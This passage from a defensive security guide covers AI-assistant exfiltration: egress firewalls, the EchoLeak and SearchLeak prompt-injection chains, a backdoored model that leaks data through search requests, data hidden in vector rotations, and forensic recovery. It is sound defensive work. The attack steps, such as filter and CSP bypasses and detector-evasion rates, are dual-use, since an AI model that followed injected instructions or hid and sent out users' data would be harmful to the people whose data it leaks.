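Many programs have a setting that sends their web traffic through a proxy, a server that makes connections on their behalf. An attacker who runs code on the vector database's server can ignore this setting and connect directly. Someone who controls the agent can just as easily bypass a list of approved websites in its instructions or tool code.

The rules therefore belong in a firewall, which passes or drops traffic regardless of how the program is configured. The assistant's programs shouldn't hold any password that can change the rules.

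A company can only filter traffic that crosses its own network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find private data in the user's inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request left from the provider's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer and company network could miss it. Customers of a hosted assistant therefore depend on the provider's rules for outbound traffic.

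### Building the rules

For an assistant that the company runs itself, an outbound request would go through these steps:

1. The firewall drops every outbound connection from the assistant's machines except those to the proxy.
2. The proxy identifies which component sent the request and checks the destination against that component's list.
3. The proxy looks up the destination's numerical address and connects to it.
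4. The proxy checks the size and contents of the request before passing it on, and keeps a log.

The third step matters because a name lookup can carry data. Suppose a compromised program looks up "account-3318.attacker.example". The company's name server would normally forward the question to the attacker's name server, revealing the number even if the firewall blocked the later connection. The assistant's machines should only be able to look up internal names, and the proxy should check its list before looking up an outside name.

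*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) also recommends that proxies block private network addresses and DNS rebinding, in which an attacker changes the address behind a domain name so that a request meant for an outside site reaches a machine inside the company.

The fourth step requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, because encryption hides everything except the destination. The proxy can then flag web addresses that contain long, random-looking strings, which are often encoded data. Some legitimate services use such strings too, so the operator has to set the threshold for flagging separately for each destination.

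An attacker can avoid this check by encoding data as ordinary words. With an agreed list of 1,024 words, each word carries 10 bits, so three words can represent any eight-digit account number. A search for three common words wouldn't look suspicious. A limit on total volume still helps against larger thefts. Sending a one-megabyte payment history would take 800,000 words, or 400 days at a limit of 2,000 words a day.

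Each component needs its own list, because a shared list would let the database use connections that only the payment tool needs.

| Component | Outbound connections it needs |
|---|---|
| Embedding service run by the company | None |
| Vector database | The company's backup store |
| Search program | The embedding service and the database |
| Program that calls the language model | The model vendor's service |
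| Email tool | The company's mail server |
| Payment tool | The bank's payment system |

The database's rule could also block the remote model download that CVE-2026-45829 relies on. These rules don't correct a tampered embedding model's passage rankings, but they still apply when the rankings are wrong, because the firewall and proxy don't use search results to decide what to allow.

### EchoLeak and the permitted route

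EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email and files. Researchers at Aim Labs built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how it worked:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The email read like instructions to a person and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier let it through.
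2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and the search retrieved part of the email. To make this likely, the attacker had repeated the instructions under many headings, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put the most sensitive information it had into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft's filter removed outside images written in the usual notation but missed a less common one.
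4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information out.

The last step initially failed because Microsoft's Content Security Policy, a list of sites from which a page may load content, didn't include the attacker's server. But the list did include Microsoft Teams, which had a service that would fetch any web address passed to it. The researchers sent the request there, and Teams forwarded the information to the attacker's server.

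The policy was outside the language model, and the browser enforced it correctly. It failed because one permitted destination would pass data to anyone. The policy also permitted every SharePoint site, including those belonging to other Microsoft customers. The researchers found a second route through their own SharePoint site, although it required the victim to accept an invitation.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it in June, and reported no known exploitation. According to Reddy and Gujral, the patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot using outside messages in some contexts. Copilot also began removing embedded images and the less common link notation from outside content. These changes limit what an attacker can get into Copilot's input, but they don't remove other forwarding services from the list of permitted sites.

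Ravia's 2025 list also included bing.com. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described an attack that used that domain. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained instructions for Copilot. Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put an email's title into an image address, and the browser requested the image before Microsoft's filter could disable it. The request went to Bing's image search, which fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too, and The Next Web reports that the company found no evidence of malicious use.

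Varonis advises operators to treat any permitted site that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route for data leaks. Permitting one exact service is safer than permitting a whole domain. For images, Reddy and Gujral suggest a proxy that accepts only signed, expiring URLs, though they didn't test this.

### When the language model sends the data

A backdoored language model can leak data without an injected instruction. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained three open models to react to particular combinations of ordinary words by reading the user's stored details and sending them to an attacker's server, disguised as a search request. In an isolated test with invented user data, this worked for more than 94 per cent of queries containing the trigger words.

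The researchers tested the attack against several rerankers, which re-score search results, and two filters for retrieved text (NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard). All of these examine search results only after the request has carried the data out, so even a perfect filter couldn't have prevented the first leak.

The attacker's reply might prompt the model to ask the user for more details. The filters could still block that reply. Of the replies that openly asked for the details, 40 per cent passed both the reranker and NeMo Guardrails, and 27 per cent passed the reranker and LLM Guard. Of those that instead hinted at the missing details in a factual statement, 87 and 81 per cent passed, respectively. The filters look for explicit instructions, which these replies did not contain.

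Zhang and Pei estimate that five exchanges with a cooperative user would reveal about 7.8 of 10 personal details. If the chance of the attack continuing at each exchange were only half, the estimate would fall to 2.6. They calculated these figures from the success rates of separate steps rather than by running full conversations. But a leak can build up gradually, so a volume limit should cover days of use as well as single requests.

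They propose several network measures but tested none of them:

- Search and web tools could contact only approved hosts, with limits on volume and on how random the parameters look.
- Software could inspect outgoing tool calls for long encoded strings or values taken from the agent's memory.
- An agent that had read private memory would need explicit permission before it could contact an outside server.

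A short list of approved hosts would probably have stopped the attack in the study, because the attack depended on reaching the attacker's own server. The accounts-payable assistant doesn't need web search, so its list can be very short.

### What vectors can reveal

Egress rules also have to cover embeddings. A company that uses an outside embedding service sends it the text of its documents. A company that creates its own embeddings but stores them with an outside database provider might send only the vectors, assuming nobody can read them.

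Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that an embedding can reveal information through its nearest neighbours. Someone who has a stolen vector and the embedding model that produced it can embed a series of guesses and see which is closest to the vector. For example, they could test whether a memo about Orrin Paper concerns a late payment or a fraud investigation. This is less useful for finding an exact account number, because texts that differ by a few digits usually have very similar embeddings. An attacker can also train a model to reconstruct text directly from embeddings. Operators should therefore protect vectors as carefully as the documents they came from.

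### Hiding data inside vectors

Vectors can also carry data unrelated to the text they represent. *VectorSmuggle* considers an employee who can alter the ingestion program and read database backups but can't copy documents out of the company, because leak-prevention software scans outgoing files. The employee hides data by making small changes to the vectors, then recovers it from a backup. Copying the database directly would be simpler, but one large, unusual transfer is more likely to raise an alarm.

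The paper tested two standard anomaly detectors, Isolation Forest and One-Class SVM, on embeddings from an OpenAI model. The table gives their AUROC, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

| Change to the vectors | Isolation Forest | One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Strong random noise | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate random noise | 86% | 100% |
| Weak random noise | 64% | 80% |
| The same shift added to every vector | 100% | 100% |
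| A small change in length | 40% | 29% |
| Small rotations | 50% | 50% |

The detectors caught the shift and all but the weakest noise. They missed small rotations and changes in length, although a change in length can carry very little data. The missed length changes contradict Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines*, which reports that detectors reliably catch such changes.

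To hide data with rotations, the attacker groups the numbers in a vector into pairs. Each pair gives the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the attacker turns the point through an angle that represents part of the data. If a vector has d numbers and each angle carries b bits, the capacity is:

C = ⌊d/2⌋ × b

The OpenAI model's vectors have 3,072 numbers, which make 1,536 pairs. At 10 bits per pair, a vector can hold 15,360 bits, or 1,920 bytes, so 26,000 vectors could hold about 50 megabytes. The recipient needs the original vectors to measure the angles, so this works best with documents that the attacker wrote or already has.

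Fifty megabytes is a theoretical maximum, because filling every pair ruins the search and makes the changes easy to detect. The next table uses the paper's results for real text, with similarity measured by cosine.

| Hidden data per vector | Similarity to the original vector | One-Class SVM's AUROC | Total in 26,000 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 0.97 to 0.98 | 58% to 61% | 1.7 MB |
| 256 bytes | 0.84 to 0.87 | 86% to 92% | 6.7 MB |
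| 512 bytes | 0.70 to 0.72 | 100% | 13.3 MB |
| 1,920 bytes | About 0 | 100% | 49.9 MB |

*VectorSmuggle* treats a similarity of 0.7 as the minimum for useful retrieval and puts the capacity at that level at about 290 bytes per vector. This appears to be a mistake. The paper's own approximation for the similarity after turning K pairs is:

cos ≈ 1 − 2K/d

For a similarity of 0.7, K is about 461, which gives 576 bytes. The results measured at 512 bytes are consistent with this larger figure. But the detector perfectly separated altered vectors from clean ones at 512 bytes, so an attacker trying to avoid detection would have to use far fewer bytes.

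Even 1.7 megabytes can hold many thousands of account numbers. The detector in that test was trained on only 27 clean vectors. In a second test, with 6,705 clean vectors from another embedding model, its AUROC for 64 bytes was 83 to 92 per cent. The paper attributes this to the larger training set. However, these vectors had only 768 numbers, so hiding 64 bytes altered four times the share of each vector. The detector did about as well in the first test when the attacker altered a similar share, so the extra training data may have made little difference.

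The hidden data survived storage in several common databases, including Chroma and Qdrant. Heavy compression with product quantization damaged it, but this also changes genuine vectors.

An egress rule that permits backups to an outside store can't distinguish altered vectors from normal ones. The operator can keep the backups on the company's network and limit who may read them. VectorPin would catch only changes made to vectors after they are signed.

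### The cost to web search and model downloads

These rules are easy to apply to the accounts-payable assistant because it contacts the same few services every day. They are harder to apply to an assistant that searches the web, since nobody can list in advance every site that might hold an answer.

The operator could permit one search provider and use only the extracts it returns. The assistant then can't open the full pages, and the provider still learns something from each query. The operator could instead give web access to a separate agent that can't read private documents. That agent can open any page, but an employee who wants to compare a supplier's website with its internal record has to combine the two by hand or approve each transfer.

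Model downloads are easier to manage. A separate machine can fetch a chosen version, check its digest and place it in an internal store for the embedding service to load. This makes updates slower and somebody has to maintain the store, but operators rarely change embedding models. Developers who try new models every week will find the delay more frustrating.

Staff will ask for exceptions when a rule blocks something they need. Allowing an entire domain is the quickest fix, but it can open the kind of route that EchoLeak used. Each exception should name the component and the exact service it needs, and have an expiry date.

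### What permitted connections still allow

An attacker can steal data through any permitted destination they can read. The company's mail server has to accept messages to suppliers, and Orrin Paper Services Ltd is a supplier. If the tool policy lets the assistant email any approved supplier, the assistant can send the attacker another firm's payment history without making a forbidden connection. Even a payment could include a few stolen details in its reference field, which the attacker would see on a bank statement.

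The fraudulent payment also uses a permitted connection. A request to pay £1,840 to the attacker's account goes to the same bank system as a request to pay Orrin Paper Ltd, and has the same size and form. To tell them apart, the proxy would need a record of which account belongs to which supplier, and the reference monitor is responsible for that check.

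## Monitoring downstream effects and recovering

A fraudulent payment that passes every check still has effects outside the assistant. Money leaves the company's bank account, and Orrin Paper Ltd sends a reminder that invoice 4471 is unpaid. The bank and the supplier keep their own records, which an attacker who controls the embedding model can't change.

This attack is hard to detect from the retriever's own output, because a tampered embedding model gives the wrong record a high score and compromised database software can report any score.

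### What to record

To investigate a payment, staff have to connect it with the search that led to it. For each request, the assistant's software should record:

- the employee's request and every search query
- the versions of the embedding model, the index and the language model
- the identifier, score and text of each passage that reached the language model
- every tool call, with its arguments and the reference monitor's decision
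- the outcome in the outside system, such as the bank's confirmation

The software should record the passages' text from the finished prompt, because their identifiers alone don't show what text the language model received. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) considers an attacker who rewrites passages after the search and before the software assembles the prompt, for example through a compromised cache. The identifiers would still be correct even though the text was false.

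The outcome needs its own entry because permission to pay doesn't prove a payment happened. AGATE, the authorisation system that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues built, updates its ledger when it permits a call, before the tool runs. It records completion separately, and only if the platform reports it.

The retrieval service shouldn't be able to edit or delete these records, or an intruder who compromised it could erase the evidence. The records will contain bank details and private correspondence, so the operator has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them. Deleting them after a month would save space, but an investigator might need records from as far back as the day the operator installed the embedding model.

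### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

A document that keeps appearing for unrelated queries may indicate a backdoor. When Xu, Hua and Xiao trained retrievers to promote the article on Pavia Cathedral, it also appeared for 1.8 to 2.7 per cent of questions to which they had not added the trigger, compared with none for the original retrievers. The trigger word "author" occurs naturally in about 0.8 per cent of TriviaQA questions, which could explain fewer than half of the article's appearances in that dataset. An operator who counted how often each document appeared could have noticed the article without knowing the trigger.

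Some documents, such as a guide to payment terms, are retrieved often for good reasons, so it helps to compare each document's retrieval count before and after a change of model. For supplier records, software can compare searches with invoices. If the record for Orrin Paper Services Ltd keeps appearing when that firm has no open invoice, somebody should look at the queries that retrieved it.

Longer and more expensive searches are another sign of compromise, since one of the backdoors lengthened searches by up to 88 per cent. Its weakest setting lengthened them by only 16 to 25 per cent but still lowered F1 by 9 to 13 points. Difficult questions, a new language model or a slow provider can also make searches longer or more expensive. A rare trigger barely changes an average, so the operator should compare similar requests, such as this month's and last month's searches for the same supplier.

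A payment to a new account deserves attention, although suppliers do change banks. But the account ending 9054 isn't new, because the attacker in our example did a small job for the company months earlier. The alert therefore has to check whether the company has paid the account before for goods from the supplier named on the purchase order. Here that supplier is Orrin Paper Ltd, and the company has never paid this account for its goods.

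Operators can also plant decoy documents, such as a record for an invented supplier with a contact address that appears nowhere else. No employee has a reason to use that address, so an email to it suggests that someone has stolen the records or that the search has gone wrong. Decoys can also cause false alarms, because a vague query can return one by chance and auditors may open it. The reference monitor should refuse payments to invented suppliers, in case the assistant mistakes one for a real supplier. A decoy wouldn't expose the attack on Orrin Paper, because that attack retrieves one particular genuine record.

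The most dependable sign is a mismatch during later reconciliation, when staff or software compare each payment on the bank statement with a purchase order and the supplier's account in the finance system. Bank fees, part payments and timing also cause harmless mismatches. The check must not take the supplier's account from the assistant's search results, or it will repeat the error.

| Attack | Sign most likely to reveal it | Why the operator might miss it |
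|---|---|---|
| Hides useful evidence | More searches that fail to find documents known to exist | Vague questions also fail |
| Promotes one document | The document appears for unrelated queries | The trigger is rare |
| Prolongs searches | Similar requests take longer and cost more | The increase is small or the trigger is rare |
| Delivers a planted instruction | A tool call unrelated to the request | The instruction causes only a false answer |
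| Returns the wrong supplier's record | Reconciliation with the purchase order | The check happens after the payment |

The operator needs to know whether the retriever or the language model caused a bad answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) separates failures where the retrieved passages lack the answer from failures where the model had the answer but didn't use it. In pilot runs on one commercial product, a third of the failures were refusals even though the retrieved passages contained the answer. A monitor that counted every refusal as a failed search would have misclassified these as retriever failures.

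The pairings in the table are inferences from how the attacks work. Xu, Hua and Xiao measured the side effects of their backdoors but didn't test whether an operator would notice them. No field test shows how often any of these signs would reveal a tampered retriever or raise a false alarm.

### How limits bound the loss

Because reconciliation happens after the money has gone, its value depends on how much the assistant can spend in the meantime. If the reference monitor limits each payment to c and the number of payments to n a day, and a perfect check takes place every t days, the greatest possible loss before discovery is:

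L = c × n × t

If payments are capped at $500 each and 20 a day, and a daily check catches every wrong one, the loss is at most one day's payments, or $500 × 20 = $10,000.

| Limits on payments | Check | Greatest loss before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| $500 each, 20 a day | Daily | $10,000 |
| $500 each, 20 a day | Weekly | $70,000 |
| $500 each, 20 a day | None | $10,000 a day, with no end date |
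| None | Daily | Whatever the company's account and its bank allow |

The first figure is right only if the daily limit applies to the whole period between one check and the next. If the limit resets at midnight and the check runs at noon, an attacker could make 20 payments in the afternoon and 20 more the next morning, doubling the loss to $20,000. A limit over any 24-hour period prevents this.

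An imperfect check also weakens the guarantee. If each daily check has a 50% chance of detecting the fraud, detection takes two days on average. The average loss is then up to $20,000, with no fixed maximum because several checks in a row could miss the fraud.

The limits have to apply to the whole company, since an attacker could otherwise start a new session for each batch of payments. AGATE can limit both single payments and a running total. A permission with such a limit doesn't cover a call whose amount AGATE can't determine. AGATE deducts the amount when it permits the call, so a payment that later fails still uses up part of the allowance.

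Tight limits create more work for people. For example, a $500 cap would send the £1,840 invoice from Orrin Paper to a person. The company could keep the same bound by raising the cap and checking proportionally more often.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its passages

Once somebody reports a wrong answer, the operator wants to know what caused it. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the proposed tool is RAGForensics, which works as follows:

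1. It takes the user's question and the wrong answer, and retrieves the top-k passages with the system's own retriever.
2. A language model judges whether each passage encourages the wrong answer, ignoring whether the passage is true.
3. RAGForensics removes the passages that do and searches again.
4. It stops when it has found k passages that the model considers harmless.

Across three attacks and three datasets, RAGForensics classified 97.4 to 99.6 per cent of passages correctly. It wrongly flagged up to 2.7 per cent of harmless passages and missed up to 3.2 per cent of planted ones. Accuracy stayed above 97 per cent when the planted text claimed to lead to the correct answer.

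RAGForensics did much worse in tests reported in *Who Taught the Lie?*, a later paper by Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), whose team shares several members with the first. Under the Phantom attack, which makes a system refuse to answer, it missed 79 per cent of planted texts on Natural Questions and 87 per cent on HotpotQA. The researchers think instructions in those texts misled the model judging them.

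Their replacement, RAGOrigin, ranks the knowledge base by similarity to the question and gives the language model one group of k texts at a time, rather than having a model judge each text. It stops when only half the groups tested so far have reproduced the wrong answer. For example, if the first group reproduces it and the second doesn't, RAGOrigin examines only those two groups.

RAGOrigin then gives every text u in those groups a responsibility score:

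RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the similarity between the text's embedding and the question's. SC measures how well a language model can predict the question from the text, and GC measures how well it can predict the wrong answer. RAGOrigin puts the three measures on a common scale, averages them, splits the texts into two clusters, and treats the higher-scoring cluster as poisoned.

Researchers tested RAGOrigin on 15 attacks and seven datasets. In the main tests, it wrongly flagged at most 3 per cent of harmless texts and missed less than 1 per cent of planted ones. After the researchers deleted the texts it flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors.

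RAGCharacter, a more recent tool described in *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026), finds the harmful words inside a passage so that an operator can keep the rest. It hides part of the recorded prompt and runs the language model again. If the wrong answer disappears, the hidden part probably caused it. It narrows its search from passages to sentences and then to phrases.

Cui and Liu compared the characters the tracing method marked with those the attacker had planted. Averaged over six language models, the F1 score was 86 to 98 on Natural Questions and 69 to 96 on MS MARCO, depending on the attack. But the test covered only answers that matched a planted falsehood. GPT-5-mini, one of the newer models, declined to answer in 88 to 97 per cent of the poisoned cases, so it produced few wrong answers to trace.

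### When tracing blames the wrong part

All three tools look for bad text. Zhang, Xin and colleagues exclude attacks on the retriever because many systems use closed-source retrievers, which they consider impractical to manipulate. That reason doesn't apply to a company that downloads its embedding model. Cui and Liu also exclude a compromised retriever. RAGForensics gets its candidate texts from the retriever.

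In the attack on Orrin Paper, the tools would probably identify the record of Orrin Paper Services Ltd, because it supplied the account number. That passage did cause the payment, but the record is genuine, and deleting it would leave the backdoor in place.

A backdoor that hides evidence could lead to the opposite mistake, a missed attack. To identify errors that no attack caused, RAGForensics removes the passages it has flagged and reruns the question. If the answer is still wrong in the same way, it attributes the error to the language model. With the evidence hidden, the model might answer wrongly from memory. RAGForensics would then find no passage to remove, get the same answer again and attribute the error to the model instead of the attack.

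To find a fault in the retriever, an investigator can change one part at a time, using separate search software:

1. Compare the passage in the recorded prompt with the database's copy and the source document. A difference shows that someone or something altered the text.
2. Embed the recorded query with a trusted copy of the same model and search the stored vectors. If the correct record now comes first, the live model or the database software is at fault.
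3. If the wrong record still comes first, re-embed the source documents with the trusted copy. If this corrects the result, the stored vectors were wrong.
4. If it doesn't, repeat the test with a different model, because the publisher's version may itself be bad.

An investigator can't always run these tests. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose assistant recommends a fraudulent product for several weeks and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be a corrupted retrieval entry, an injected instruction, poisoned training data, a model update or a weak check on tools. The firm can examine its logs and rerun the parts it controls, but only the model's provider can inspect the model. A regulator who sees only the outputs can conclude less with confidence. A company that uses a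 provider's embedding service can't inspect the embedding model either, and if the provider changes that model without notice, nobody outside the provider can repeat the original search.

### Recovering in order

The operator shouldn't wait for a full explanation before acting. A sensible order is:

1. **Stop consequential actions.** Disable the payment and email tools and hold any payments that the bank hasn't yet sent. Staff can pay urgent invoices by hand from the finance system.
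2. **Revoke credentials.** Replace every password and key that the compromised component could reach, and cancel unused approvals. An intruder with a working database password could undo the later steps.
3. **Keep the evidence.** Copy the model file, vector database, settings and logs, and record a digest of each copy.
4. **Restore a trusted embedding model.** Find out how the bad version arrived, then install a verified one by a route the attacker can't use.
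5. **Re-embed the source documents.** Build a new index and test it before connecting it to the assistant.
6. **Review past actions.** Find the payments and messages that depended on bad searches, and reverse or correct them where possible.

The first three steps can interfere with one another. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to start with the most short-lived evidence, including the text in the model's input and the contents of a processor's memory. Restarting a server to cut off an intruder would destroy some of this evidence. It is better to disconnect the server from the network and leave it running while someone copies its memory.

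Re-embedding is necessary because vectors from different models aren't comparable. Suppose a replacement model works like the original except that it rotates every embedding 90 degrees clockwise. The query about Orrin Paper Ltd moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, −0.8).

| Stored vectors | Score of Orrin Paper Ltd | Score of Orrin Paper Services Ltd |
|---|---|---|
| Re-embedded with the new model, at (0.8, −0.6) and (0, −1) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
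| Left over from the old model, at (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) | −0.28 | 0.60 |

The new model is as good as the old one, but it returns the wrong company when used to search the old vectors. If the two models produce vectors of different lengths, the database will usually reject the query. If the lengths match, the search runs and gives no warning. The operator should therefore build a separate index with the new model, then switch all queries to it at once.

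The index may still need rebuilding after staff restore an untampered copy of the same model. In Xu, Hua and Xiao's scenario, the company builds its index with the tampered model, so the stored vectors may be wrong as well. Staff should build the new index from the original documents, but they first have to check those that arrived during the attack, or the index will include any forgeries among them.

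For the last step, software can repeat every recorded query with the restored retriever and list the payments for which a different supplier's record now comes first. It can also check all payments made since the bad model was installed against the finance system, which would catch errors that the logs missed. The company should contact its bank immediately about any wrong payment, but the bank may not be able to recover the money. Messages that leaked a payment history are even harder to remedy, because the company cannot undo the disclosure.

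Researchers have studied repair much less than attack. In their survey, Xu and colleagues count only 4 papers mainly about the knowledge base's integrity, provenance or repair, about a tenth as many as there are on poisoning it. None of the work described here tests the whole recovery sequence.

### Memories written during the attack

Some assistants save notes from one task and retrieve them in later ones. After paying invoice 4471, the assistant might save "Orrin Paper's account ends in 9054". If the operator replaces the embedding model and rebuilds the supplier index but keeps this note, the assistant may retrieve it next month and pay the attacker again, even though the retriever is now working correctly.

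Attackers can also target memory directly. The survey lists three such attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, which plant records that affect an agent's later searches, plans or actions. AGATE treats memory as a protected asset for the same reason, and counts a memory entry that carries an attacker's influence into later sessions as a harm in itself.

The operator should set aside every note that the assistant wrote after the bad model went into use. Starting from the first known fraud would be too late, because the model may have returned false results for weeks before anyone noticed. Notes written after the repair can also be bad if the assistant based them on notes from the affected period.

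Each note therefore needs a date, the identifiers of the passages and notes it was based on, and the version of the embedding model in use. Software can then find everything that came from a bad search and keep the rest. Without this information, the safest choice is to delete the whole memory. The assistant would lose useful details, such as which manager handles a supplier's queries, but staff can enter those again from records they trust.
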